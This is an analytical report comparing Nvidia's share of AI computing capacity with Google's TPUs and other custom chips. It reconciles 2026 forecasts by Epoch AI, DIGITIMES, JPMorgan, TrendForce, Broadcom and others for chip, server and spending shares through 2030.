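Most of the fall in Nvidia's share from 87 to 69 percent during 2024 is an artifact of the data. Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so the table includes none of their chips before then. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts these companies at less than 10 percent of production in early 2024, although the quarterly estimates published with that analysis add up to about 25 percent. Even a 10 percent share for them at the end of 2023 would have lowered Nvidia's from 87 to 78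 percent.

Comparing Nvidia with Google alone avoids the problem, since both have full data from 2023. Nvidia supplied 85 percent of the computing power the two sold in 2023, 82 percent in 2024 and 76 percent in 2025. Google's share therefore rose by three points in 2024 and six in 2025. The faster gain in 2025 came with the v6e, which gave Google about three times as much peak compute per dollar as the v5e it replaced. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2030 is assuming that later TPUs will keep improving faster than Nvidia's chips or that Google will keep raising its orders faster than Nvidia's customers do.

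### The newest figures, from 2026

Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's latest estimate for a single designer, estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times the total for the same quarter of 2025. The compute sold each quarter across the whole market has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the market kept to that pace, Google's share of new shipments in the third quarter of 2026 was a little over a fifth, about the same as a year earlier.

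Estimating Nvidia's sales for this comparison takes some guesswork. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) gives Nvidia's data-center revenue as $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. If 84 percent of that was compute, as in 2025, and all the compute revenue came from GB300s at $43,000 each, Nvidia sold about 2.1 million GPUs, or 5.3 million H100e. It would then have supplied about 73 percent of the two companies' combined total, compared with 75 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate is too rough for that difference to be meaningful. Some of the revenue came from Rubin GPUs, whose price and speed differ from the GB300's, expensive memory may have raised prices, and the TPU figure leaves out any chips that MediaTek supplied.

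The calculation for Google has also become harder, because subtracting one disclosed customer from Broadcom's AI revenue no longer isolates the TPU. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). Broadcom said on its earnings call that shipments were rising for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as well as Google, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

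HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. If custom chips still make up 65 percent of Broadcom's $16.7 billion in quarterly AI revenue, Google's share is $8.5 billion, or about 700,000 TPUs at Ironwood's price of $12,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the quarter is 800,000. Custom chips' share has probably risen above 65 percent, because CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's AI networking revenue only "more than doubled" while its total AI revenue more than tripled. A larger custom share would close the gap between the two estimates, and so would Anthropic's direct purchases, if HSBC didn't count them as Google's.

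### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI thinks the chip families it doesn't cover account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. If they accounted for the full 10 percent, Nvidia's share would fall from 66 to 60 percent. The custom share would rise from 24 to about 31 percent if all the missing chips were custom, but it would rise by less than that because some are merchant chips from Intel and from start-ups such as Cerebras.

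Epoch AI's count is known to miss some custom chips, which makes the custom share look smaller than it is, but the missing chips probably add little compute in total. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips. Most are likely early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Half a million chips at a fifth of an H100 each would add 100,000 H100e, or 0.5 percent of the fleet. Microsoft has disclosed too little about its Maia chips for a similar estimate, though Epoch AI judges that Microsoft and Meta both make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. The count also leaves out Trainium3. Morgan Stanley forecast early in 2025 that TSMC would produce about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year.

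The dataset also omits Google's TPUs from before November 2022, which makes Google's 5 percent share at the end of that year nearly meaningless. The omission hardly matters by 2025, because a TPU v4 equals 0.14 H100e, so even a million uncounted ones would add less than 1 percent to the fleet. Counting Nvidia's sales from before 2022, which the dataset also excludes, would offset part of the resulting increase in Google's share.

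Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped. Subtracting them would lower Nvidia's share, because older chips are more likely to be Nvidia's. If every chip sold before 2024 had gone out of service by the end of 2025, Nvidia's share would be 65 percent instead of 66 and Google's 19 percent instead of 18. The effect is small because the fleet is growing fast. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a quarter's shipments are about 16 times those of three years before.

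The delay between delivery and use could matter more when growth is fast, but it is hard to say which designers it would favor. Public lists of data centers are too incomplete to settle this. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks named clusters of Nvidia GPUs and had found 461,000 deployed Hoppers by July 2026, about 12 percent of the number Nvidia says it sold. It had found 120,000 Blackwells, or 4 percent of the number Nvidia had already shipped nine months earlier. Most of the missing chips are presumably in use in cloud data centers whose owners don't publish GPU counts.

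### Two measures that put Nvidia higher

The same index counts how often AI research papers name each kind of chip. Nvidia's chips account for 44,715 of the 49,339 mentions projected for 2026, or about 91 percent. The projection uses real counts up to June 1 and an adjusted estimate for the rest of the year.

Each mention counts the same whether the researchers used one GPU or ten thousand. About 15 percent of Nvidia's mentions are of the RTX 4090, a gaming card that Epoch AI doesn't count, and another third are of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Blackwell, which had made up most of Nvidia's sales since the middle of 2025, accounts for 2 percent. Apple's chips, which people mostly buy inside laptops and desktops, have more mentions than AMD's. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7 percent in a year when Google was buying far more of them, because the companies that use TPUs most publish little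 about their best models. Air Street Press itself calls citations a poor measure of what closed laboratories use.

The 91 percent figure is better evidence about researchers' habits and software, which affect how fast custom chips can spread beyond their owners by 2030. It provides almost no evidence of how much compute those chips supply now.

In June 2026, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training into inference, where it had a 74 percent share (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*). This may well be a share of sales, since Chen describes inference as a fast-growing segment of the AI market that generates revenue. But the unit is not stated, so the figure could instead count chips or answers generated. It is also unclear whether it includes the TPUs on which Google runs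 its own products.

Nvidia's share depends heavily on the unit. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia received 79 percent of spending on AI chips and supplied 64 percent of the computing power bought. If the 74 percent is a share of spending, it is lower than Nvidia's share of all chip spending the year before, and would hardly suggest that its dominance is growing. If it is a share of inference work, Nvidia could still have two-thirds of the fleet, because H100e doesn't account for the 4-bit arithmetic and large memory that help Nvidia's newest GPUs generate text. Forecasters who start from 74 percent have to assume one of these readings, while those who start from 66 percent of H100e can at least trace the number to its source.

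## Reading forecasts that count chips and servers

Most published forecasts measure custom chips' share of the chips or servers that suppliers will ship in a given year. For 2026, recent forecasts range from 28 to 46 percent. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but much of it exists because the forecasters count different things.

### Forecasts of chips

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese publisher that tracks the electronics supply chain, released one of the newest forecasts in October. Its *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts shipments of 25.95 million high-end accelerators in 2027. It also gives growth rates, so dividing each 2027 figure by one plus its growth rate gives the 2026 figure. For custom chips, that is 15.262 million ÷ 2.109, or 7.24 million.

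| | 2026 (implied) | Share | Growth | 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All custom chips | 7.24 million | 46% | 111% | 15.26 million | 59% |
| Google's TPUs alone | 3.42 million | 22% | 134% | 8.01 million | 31% |
| Nvidia | 7.70 million | 49% | 18% | 9.10 million | 35% |
| Other GPUs (remainder) | 0.84 million | 5% | 89% | 1.59 million | 6% |
| Total | 15.78 million | 100% | 64.5% | 25.95 million | 100% |

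Custom chips would outnumber GPUs for the first time in 2027 and account for 8.0 million of the 10.2 million extra chips. Nvidia would still be the largest single vendor. Its shipments would keep growing, but more slowly than other companies' shipments, so its share would fall.

JPMorgan published a similar forecast in September. 李 (2026), in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑*, reports that the bank expects custom chips to make up 41 percent of accelerator units in 2026, 54 percent in 2027 and 55 percent in 2028. JPMorgan's figures are about five points below DIGITIMES's in the two years both forecasts cover.

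Older forecasts put the crossover later. In August 2025, the market research firm Dell'Oro expected custom chips to reach half of all accelerator shipments by 2029, according to insideHPC's *Study* (2025). Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026), published in January, predicted custom chips would pass 15 million units and overtake data-center GPUs in 2028. Counterpoint's forecast covers the ten largest companies with custom chips, including ByteDance.

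Counterpoint's announcement doesn't give yearly totals, but its other figures are enough to estimate them. Google had 64 percent of custom shipments in 2024. If it received 2.19 million TPUs that year, as Epoch AI estimates, the total was 3.4 million chips. Counterpoint expected that total to triple by 2027, to 10.3 million. Assuming steady growth between those years, the 2026 total is 7.1 million, and the five years to 2028 add up to just over 40 million, which matches Counterpoint's published cumulative figure.

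Counterpoint in January and DIGITIMES in October therefore had almost the same number of custom chips for 2026. They also agree that Google will have about 52 percent of custom shipments in 2027. They differ mainly on the 2027 total, 10.3 million against 15.3 million.

### Forecasts of servers

The research firm TrendForce counts servers, and its percentages are much lower. In March 2026, it forecast that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments that year and nearly 40 percent by 2030. TrendForce's January report, *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), put GPU servers at 69.7 percent of 2026 shipments, which leaves 2.5 percent for everything else.

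A newer server forecast, DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (November 30, 2026), is far more favorable to custom chips. It projects that suppliers will ship 4.65 million AI servers in 2027 and that Google's TPU servers alone will make up more than 40 percent of them, putting Google ahead of Nvidia.

| Forecaster | Date | What it counts | Custom share | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
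| Dell'Oro | August 2025 | Data-center accelerators | 50% by 2029 | 2029 |
| Counterpoint | January 2026 | Custom chips of ten companies, against data-center GPUs | Over 50% in 2028 | 2028 |
| TrendForce | March 2026 | AI servers | 27.8% in 2026, nearly 40% by 2030 | 2030 |
| JPMorgan | September 2026 | Accelerators | 41% in 2026, 54% in 2027, 55% in 2028 | 2028 |
| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | High-end cloud accelerators | 46% in 2026, 59% in 2027 | 2027 |
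| DIGITIMES | November 2026 | AI servers | Google alone over 40% in 2027 | 2027 |

### Converting servers into chips

DIGITIMES's October forecast counts chips and its November forecast counts servers, so Nvidia can be ahead of Google in the first and behind it in the second without the two contradicting each other. In the November forecast, TPU servers are 40 percent of 4.65 million servers, or 1.86 million. Dividing the 8.01 million TPUs in the October forecast by that number gives at most 4.3 chips per server, so DIGITIMES is probably counting each group of four TPUs as one server.

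Nvidia's servers must hold more chips on average. If each held four GPUs, Nvidia's 9.10 million GPUs would fill 2.27 million servers, or 49 percent of the total, and Nvidia would probably still be ahead. If each held eight, the GPUs would fill 1.14 million servers, or 24 percent. The November headline is therefore consistent with the October chip counts and isn't evidence that Google's prospects improved in the six weeks between them.

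The same reasoning makes TrendForce's figures harder to explain. In its 2026 forecast, custom chips would make up 29 percent of units if custom and GPU servers held equal numbers of chips, but only 17 percent if each custom server held four and each GPU server eight. To match JPMorgan's 41 percent or DIGITIMES's 46 percent, custom servers would have to hold 1.7 to 2.1 times as many chips as GPU servers.

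That could happen if TrendForce counts each tray in Nvidia's racks as a server. An NVL72 rack contains 18 trays with four GPUs each, so a firm can count it as one server or as 18. TrendForce also seems to include less powerful hardware. I-Connect007's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth*, which reprints a TrendForce release from October 2025, describes mid-range AI chips that use graphics memory instead of HBM. Servers with one or two such GPUs would raise the GPU share of servers without adding many chips. TrendForce may also have expected fewer custom chips than the later forecasts did.

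Research firms disagree on how many AI servers there are. The Taiwanese institute MIC expects 5.4 million in 2027 (Taipei Times, 2026), 16 percent more than DIGITIMES expects. MIC's growth rates imply that AI servers would be 28 percent of all servers in 2026. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) put them at 17 percent for the same year. TrendForce later raised its growth forecast for AI servers from over 20 percent to over 28 percent, but that would add only about one percentage point to their share.

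### Deciding which chips to include

"High-end" has no standard definition, and including or excluding a few types of chip can explain much of the difference between JPMorgan's and DIGITIMES's forecasts. For 2026, the two would agree if JPMorgan counted 1.9 million more GPUs, or if it left out 1.3 million of the custom chips that DIGITIMES counts.

Small inference chips are one possible explanation for the gap between the October forecast and JPMorgan's. DIGITIMES's *Google TPU stays strong, Inventec confident for 2026 server outlook*, from December 2025, forecast that Amazon would receive 1.47 million custom chips in 2026, Meta 600,000 and Microsoft 330,000. Leaving out Meta's and Microsoft's chips would lower the custom share in the October forecast from 46 to 42 percent, close to JPMorgan's figure. A forecaster could reasonably exclude Meta's slower chips.

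Chinese chips cause a similar problem. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Data Center IT Component Market Growth* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding their use of custom accelerators, and TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2025) covers custom accelerators at ByteDance and Alibaba. Some analysts may also list Huawei's Ascend, a merchant chip, as an ASIC. For each million chips that DIGITIMES moved from custom to merchant, its forecast of the custom share for 2027 would fall by about four points, so counting a million Ascends as custom could account for most of the difference between its forecast and JPMorgan's.

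A broader definition changes the total much more. Dell'Oro Group's *データセンターIT向け半導体とコンポーネントの5年予測レポート* (2026) counts FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture, as accelerators. AAP's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* summarizes another DIGITIMES forecast, of 53.4 million data-center AI chips in 2030. That total includes mid-range GPUs, ordinary processors and networking chips, so dividing a forecast of TPUs by it would make Google's share of accelerators look far too small.

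### The disagreement about 2027

The ratio of custom units to GPU units is a better basis for comparing forecasts than their shares, because it grows at the same rate whether a forecaster counts chips or servers, as long as the number of chips in each kind of server stays the same. The TrendForce calculation below uses 40 percent for "nearly 40 percent" and holds the share of other servers at 2.5 percent.

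| Forecast | Period | Custom units per 100 GPU units | Growth in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce (servers) | 2026–2030 | 40 to 70 | 74%, or 15% a year |
| DIGITIMES (chips) | 2026–2027 | 85 to 143 | 68% |
| JPMorgan (chips) | 2026–2027 | 69 to 117 | 69% |
| JPMorgan (chips) | 2027–2028 | 117 to 122 | 4% |

JPMorgan and DIGITIMES expect almost exactly the same shift toward custom chips for 2027. They disagree about the starting point, probably because they include different things in their counts. TrendForce disagrees with them more seriously, because it expected about the same shift to take four years.

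In late 2025, DIGITIMES also expected a slow shift. It forecast that shipments would grow in 2026 by 64.2 percent for custom servers and 43.8 percent for GPU servers, which would raise the ratio of custom to GPU servers by only 14 percent. The faster forecasts all date from September 2026 or later, when forecasters knew more about orders for 2027. The predicted crossover has also moved earlier, from 2029 in Dell'Oro's August 2025 forecast to 2028 in Counterpoint's and 2027 in the two newest. These forecasts come from different firms using different definitions, so the dates don't show how much any one firm revised its forecast.

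Much of the jump depends on Google. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the brokerage GF Securities expects TPU shipments of 4.50 million in 2026 and 8.84 million in 2027. Those forecasts are 32 percent above DIGITIMES's for 2026 but only 10 percent above for 2027. Duprey also reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, began recording revenue from TPU systems in customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet expects most of the revenue from those agreements in 2027. This gives some independent support for a large increase that year.

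Epoch AI's shipment estimates suggest more caution about these forecasts. Broadcom shipped roughly 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter of 2026 and 800,000 in the third. If the first quarter matched the second, the total through September was 1.8 million. To reach DIGITIMES's 3.4 million for the year, Broadcom would then need to ship about 1.65 million in the fourth quarter, twice as many as in the third. To reach GF's figure, it would need to ship 2.7 million that quarter.

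TPUs from MediaTek could fill part of the gap, although Counterpoint Research reported in January that MediaTek's production was running about a year late. Epoch AI's estimate could also be too low. If the true quarterly figures were 1.5 times higher, roughly the upper end of its usual range, reaching DIGITIMES's forecast would take fewer than 800,000 TPUs in the fourth quarter, but reaching GF's would still take more than 1.8 million. DIGITIMES's 2026 figure is therefore more plausible than GF's. DIGITIMES's forecast of 8 million for 2027 averages 2 million a quarter, 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026.

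Component shortages could hold back both Google and Nvidia. For 2027, DIGITIMES points to HBM, circuit boards and the substrates that connect chips to them. *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth as Nvidia's Vera Rubin* (Lee and Li, 2026) also reports supply constraints on Nvidia's newest system. If Google can't get enough parts, the jump will be smaller or later. A shortage that mainly affected Nvidia would raise the custom share even if Google missed its target. Chips can also arrive before there is power to run them. In November, DIGITIMES noted that North American data centers had built up large stocks of unfinished equipment because of electricity shortages.

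### Why JPMorgan's share flattens in 2028

JPMorgan forecasts that custom chips' share will rise by 13 points in 2027 and by one point in 2028. 李's account gives no reason for the slowdown. The one-point rise means that custom shipments grow about 4 percent faster than GPU shipments that year, so they can keep growing even though their share is nearly flat.

One possible explanation for the flat share is a slowdown in cloud companies' capital spending, which the bank expects to rise by 48 percent in 2027, to $1.41 trillion, and by only 9 percent in 2028. Slower spending growth would reduce growth in both kinds of chip, so it would explain a flat share only if it affected custom chips more. It might, because cloud companies are the main buyers of custom chips, while Nvidia also sells to governments and many smaller firms.

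Supply shortages could have a similar effect. If they limit Nvidia's shipments in 2027, some of its orders will move into 2028 and raise its shipments that year. The jump in the custom share would then partly reflect delayed GPUs, so JPMorgan's two-year change would be more informative than either year alone.

Custom chips' share of computing power could also keep rising while their share of units stays the same, if each module contains more silicon. Broadcom's supply agreement with Google runs from 2026 to 2031 and provides for TPU revenue to rise every year, which makes a drop in Google's orders unlikely. But revenue can rise faster than units if each module becomes larger and more expensive. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports that the ninth-generation TPU will have four compute dies.

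Fubon, a Taiwanese financial firm, has a higher TPU forecast, though TechSpot labels it a rumor. Fubon expects Google to deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, and Nvidia's annual shipments to rise from 8.2 million GPUs in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028. If the TPU figure is for 2028 alone, and everyone else ships as many chips that year as DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027, custom chips would make up 58 to 61 percent of units in 2028. If Google deploys those TPUs over more than one year, the share would be lower and could match JPMorgan's 55 percent. The disagreement depends on how many TPUs Google can get made, so agreeing on definitions alone wouldn't settle it.

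### Forecasts that reach 2030

Of these forecasts, only TrendForce's includes a published custom share for 2030. Dell'Oro Group (2026) extended its forecast to 2030 in the summer of 2026, but its announcement said only that accelerators will "increasingly shift toward custom silicon". TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecasts that the number of AI processors and accelerators will grow by 18 percent a year to 2030, but doesn't separate custom chips from GPUs. That rate also covers ordinary processors for AI, so it isn't a good guide to how fast accelerator shipments will grow.

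TrendForce's 40 percent is a share of servers, and the custom share of chips could be higher. TrendForce expects the ratio of custom to other servers to grow 74 percent from 2026 to 2030. If the same ratio for chips grows as much, the custom share of chips in 2030 would be 55 percent starting from JPMorgan's 2026 figure, or 60 percent starting from DIGITIMES's. JPMorgan's own forecast would also give 55 percent in 2030 if the share stayed flat after 2028. TrendForce and JPMorgan could therefore agree about 2030 but disagree about how soon custom chips will reach that share.

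If custom chips jump to 59 percent in 2027, as DIGITIMES expects, and the ratio then grows at TrendForce's 15 percent a year, their share will be 68 percent in 2030. The newer forecasts thus point to custom chips making up roughly 55 to 68 percent of accelerators shipped in 2030. The share could be lower if the 2027 jump falls short or Nvidia regains share afterward.

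## Reading forecasts of spending on accelerators

Custom chips account for a much smaller share of spending than of shipments. Most forecasters who count chips expect custom chips to pass half of shipments in 2027 or 2028, while those who count dollars have usually given them 20 to 25 percent of the accelerator market in 2030. Both can be right because an Nvidia GPU sells for several times as much as a custom chip. Recent figures from Broadcom and SemiAnalysis suggest a higher share of spending, perhaps 30 to 50 percent, though this estimate depends heavily on the forecast used for the total market.

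### Forecasts that divide the market

In May 2025, TechInsights forecast a market of $457 billion in 2030, with $342 billion for GPUs, $104 billion for custom chips and $12 billion for ordinary processors used for AI. Excluding the ordinary processors, custom chips make up 23 percent of the forecast spending. The forecast covers chips and accelerator cards but not racks or switches.

Both halves of that forecast now look too low. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's compute sales ran at an estimated $360 billion a year, more than TechInsights had expected from all GPU makers in 2030. The firm has since raised its total several times. Its *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q2 2025* (2025) forecast that the market would pass $500 billion in 2029. Two months later, the firm moved that date to 2028 and forecast more than $800 billion for 2030.

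The January announcement doesn't break down the $800 billion. According to the announcement, TechInsights raised its custom-chip forecast because Google and Amazon planned more capacity and because memory per chip was growing faster in custom chips than in GPUs. The added memory raises custom chips' share of spending without adding any arithmetic units.

Yole Group's *Generative AI at the Core of a $372 Billion Data Center Processor* (2025) implies that custom chips will account for between 11 and 36 percent of spending on GPUs and custom AI chips in 2030, though it doesn't give a share directly. Subtracting Yole's forecasts for CPUs, networking chips, FPGAs and cryptocurrency chips from the $372 billion total leaves $313 billion for GPUs and custom AI chips. Yole expects GPUs to exceed $200 billion, which leaves less than $113 billion, or 36 percent, for custom chips. It also expects custom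 chips to be the second-largest category, ahead of server CPUs at $35.6 billion, so their share must be above 11 percent. Yole counts Huawei's Ascend as an in-house chip, so its custom category is slightly too broad for comparison with the other forecasts.

DIGITIMES measured packaging revenue, most of which goes to TSMC. In December 2025 it forecast that packaging for GPUs would still bring in over 40 percent more than packaging for custom chips in 2030, as AAP reports. For every dollar spent on packaging custom chips, at least $1.40 would go to GPUs, so the custom share of the two can be at most

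1 ÷ (1 + 1.4) = 42 percent.

The whole packaging market would be $53.1 billion that year, up from $5.6 billion in 2024, which leaves at most about $22 billion for custom chips.

Packaging prices exclude Nvidia's and Broadcom's margins, so custom chips would have a smaller share of accelerator spending than of packaging revenue. If packaging is the same fraction of production cost for both kinds of chip, and Nvidia's margin is 75 percent and Broadcom's 60 percent, then 42 percent of packaging revenue corresponds to about 31 percent of spending. The 42 percent cap may be out of date. DIGITIMES now expects 143 custom chips for every 100 GPUs in 2027. If that ratio lasted until 2030, each GPU would have to bring in twice as much packaging revenue as each custom chip for GPUs to stay 40 percent ahead in total packaging revenue.

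Sina's *机构：定制AI芯片或将占据更多AI加速器市场份额* (2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects custom chips' share of the accelerator market to double from 10 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2027. The article puts the whole 2027 market at $50 billion, presumably a misprint for $500 billion, since Nvidia alone sells more than $50 billion in a quarter. The 10 percent figure for 2025 is reasonable, because Google's $12 billion of TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 chips at about $4,000 each and a smaller amount for Meta add up to roughly 8 or 9 percent of that year's market.

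Bloomberg Intelligence expects custom-chip sales to grow by 44.6 percent a year through 2033 and GPU sales by 16.1 percent, according to *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* (Crosley, 2026). At those rates, the ratio of custom-chip to GPU sales grows by 25 percent a year. If custom chips started with Bernstein's figure of 10 percent of the market in 2025, they would have 25 percent in 2030. This result combines two firms' figures, and Bloomberg's own starting share may differ.

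AMD's forecast is almost the same. In the transcript of AMD's *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference* (2025), its finance chief, Jean Hu, says that custom silicon will be 20 to 25 percent of a data-center market worth more than $1 trillion in 2030. Her colleague Matt Ramsay gives GPUs the other 75 to 80 percent. The $1 trillion figure also includes CPUs and some networking, but the two shares already add up to 100 percent, so they probably describe accelerators alone. AMD sells GPUs, so it had an obvious interest in a low custom share, and Hu was answering a question about whether Google's success with TPUs would shrink AMD's market. She said, however, that AMD had held this view all along.

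| Forecast | What it counts | Custom share |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, May 2025 | Chips and accelerator cards, without CPUs | 23% in 2030 |
| Yole Group, 2025 | Processor chips | 11–36% in 2030 (implied) |
| DIGITIMES, December 2025 | Packaging of GPUs and custom chips | Under 42% in 2030 |
| AMD, December 2025 | Probably accelerators alone | 20–25% in 2030 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, by February 2026 | Accelerators, details not stated | 25% in 2030 (from Bernstein's 2025 share) |
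| Bernstein, August 2026 | Accelerators, details not stated | 20% in 2027 |

Custom chips' share of units can differ from their share of revenue, even within one firm's forecast. In August 2025, Dell'Oro predicted that custom chips would reach half of all accelerator shipments by 2029, in a market worth $446 billion, but that merchant GPUs would still dominate revenue, insideHPC reports.

### Totals that don't match

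Many forecasts give only a total, and dividing one firm's custom-chip figure by another firm's total can give a badly wrong share. In August 2025, Omdia (2025) forecast a $286 billion market in 2030 for GPUs, custom and merchant AI chips, FPGAs used for AI and CPUs with AI hardware. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Chips for Data Center and Cloud to Exceed $400 Billion* (2025) gives the research firm IDTechEx's figure for a similar range of chips. Nvidia's current annual sales exceed Omdia's total for the market in 2030.

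Definitions also change, sometimes within one company. AMD's June 2025 estimate was $500 billion and covered only accelerators. AMD raised it to $1 trillion in November, when it added CPUs and networking (CRN Asia, *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share*, 2025). In its July slides, AMD (2026) forecast about $1.4 trillion for accelerators alone in 2030, up from $200 billion in 2025. S&P Global (2026) describes the same $1.4 trillion as accelerators and systems, so the figure may include some server hardware.

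Nvidia's figure is even larger. TrendForce (2025) reports that Huang has projected an AI infrastructure market of $3 to 4 trillion by 2030. AMD counts only chips it could sell itself and excludes racks, cables and buildings. Nvidia sells whole racks and much of the networking between them, so it has reason to present the market as broadly as possible. Its figure does not show how much would go to custom chips, and using it as the denominator would make their share look tiny.

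### From JPMorgan's 2026 estimate to 2030

JPMorgan puts the custom-chip market at $60 to 70 billion in 2026 and expects it to grow by more than 40 to 50 percent a year over the next few years, according to 李. The bank's forecast doesn't reach 2030, but the arithmetic is simple:

- Low case: $60 billion × 1.4⁴ = $230 billion.
- High case: $70 billion × 1.5⁴ = $354 billion.

The high case is about what Nvidia now sells in a year.

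Broadcom expects faster growth. CRN reports that the company told investors in September that its AI revenue would be $58 billion in fiscal 2026, about $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028. Custom chips made up 73 percent of AI revenue in its latest quarter, and chief executive Hock Tan expects networking to grow at the same rate. If the 73 percent share holds, custom chips would bring Broadcom $42 billion, $84 billion and $168 billion in those years.

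JPMorgan puts Broadcom's share of the custom market at 80 to 85 percent, so Broadcom's outlook implies a custom market of about $100 billion in 2027. That agrees with Bernstein's estimate of 20 percent of $500 billion, and with JPMorgan's growth rates, which give $84 to 105 billion. The estimates diverge in 2028, when Broadcom's outlook implies about $200 billion and JPMorgan's rates give $118 to 158 billion. If the market reached Broadcom's level in 2028 and then grew at JPMorgan's rates, it would be worth $390 to 470 billion in 2030.

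There are reasons to take Broadcom's outlook seriously, even though the company profits when customers and investors believe that custom chips will spread. Tan said Broadcom had secured enough supply to meet the outlook and that demand for 2027 exceeded it. Some analysts on the call thought the outlook was cautious. Broadcom has also had to raise its expectations before. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry enters giga cycle as AI infrastructure spending reshapes demand* reports an earlier expectation that Broadcom's custom-chip business would exceed $100 billion by the end of the decade, and the new outlook passes that figure in fiscal 2028. The main risk Tan named is that customers won't have data centers ready for the chips.

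Turning these amounts into shares requires a forecast of total spending, and recent forecasts vary widely. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) gives the consultancy Creative Strategies' forecast of $1.36 trillion in 2030 for merchant and custom accelerators together. SemiAnalysis now expects $923 billion, according to *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

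| Total market in 2030 | Custom share at JPMorgan's growth rates | Custom share from Broadcom's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, $923 billion | 25–38% | 42–51% |
| Creative Strategies, $1.36 trillion | 17–26% | 29–35% |
| AMD, $1.4 trillion | 16–25% | 28–34% |

The column based on Broadcom's outlook deserves more weight, because it relies on a supplier's planned deliveries through 2028, while JPMorgan's rates are rounded and the bank presents them as a minimum. The top of the Broadcom column is less convincing, because SemiAnalysis reached its low total mostly by cutting its forecast for Nvidia, but a weaker market could also reduce Broadcom's sales after 2028.

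Custom chips accounted for about 17 percent of accelerator spending in the autumn of 2026. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the quarter ending around the start of November, including about $16 billion from custom chips. Other design partners bring the custom-chip total to about $19 billion, compared with about $90 billion of compute revenue at Nvidia. Including AMD's and Huawei's sales would lower the share a little. To reach 30 percent in 2030, custom-chip sales would have to grow about 20 percent a year faster than sales of merchant chips.

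### SemiAnalysis's lower forecast for Nvidia

The newest evidence, SemiAnalysis's revision of November 2026, strongly favors custom chips. The firm cut its 2030 forecasts for total accelerator spending by 40 percent and for Nvidia's computing revenue by 66 percent, but left its forecast of Broadcom's custom-chip volume unchanged. According to EconoTimes, the main causes were slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers and tighter financing. Nvidia sells more to small cloud companies, which depend on borrowing, while Broadcom can guarantee some of its customers' loans.

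These percentages imply that Nvidia's share is at most about 34 percent, unless SemiAnalysis raised its sales forecasts for some other suppliers. A 40 percent cut that leaves $923 billion means SemiAnalysis had previously forecast about $1,540 billion, so it removed $615 billion. If all of that came from Nvidia and made up 66 percent of Nvidia's earlier figure, Nvidia would be left with about $317 billion, or 34 percent of the market. Its share would be lower if SemiAnalysis also cut its forecasts for other suppliers.

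Custom chips would then probably take more than half of all spending, since AMD, Huawei and the other merchant vendors would have to share what was left. But $317 billion is less than Nvidia's current annual rate of sales, and it would be remarkable to forecast a fall in those sales while the market keeps growing. The two percentages may cover different things. For example, Nvidia's computing revenue includes some complete servers, while the total may count only accelerators. The revision is good evidence that weak financing would hurt Nvidia more than Broadcom, but 34 percent is too uncertain to use as an estimate of Nvidia's share.

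### Why shares of spending lag behind shares of compute

Most of these forecasts add up what suppliers charge. They count a GPU at Nvidia's price, which includes the profit on designing it, and a TPU at Broadcom's price. Google's engineers also designed much of the TPU, but Google records their work as salaries, and no supplier reports it as revenue.

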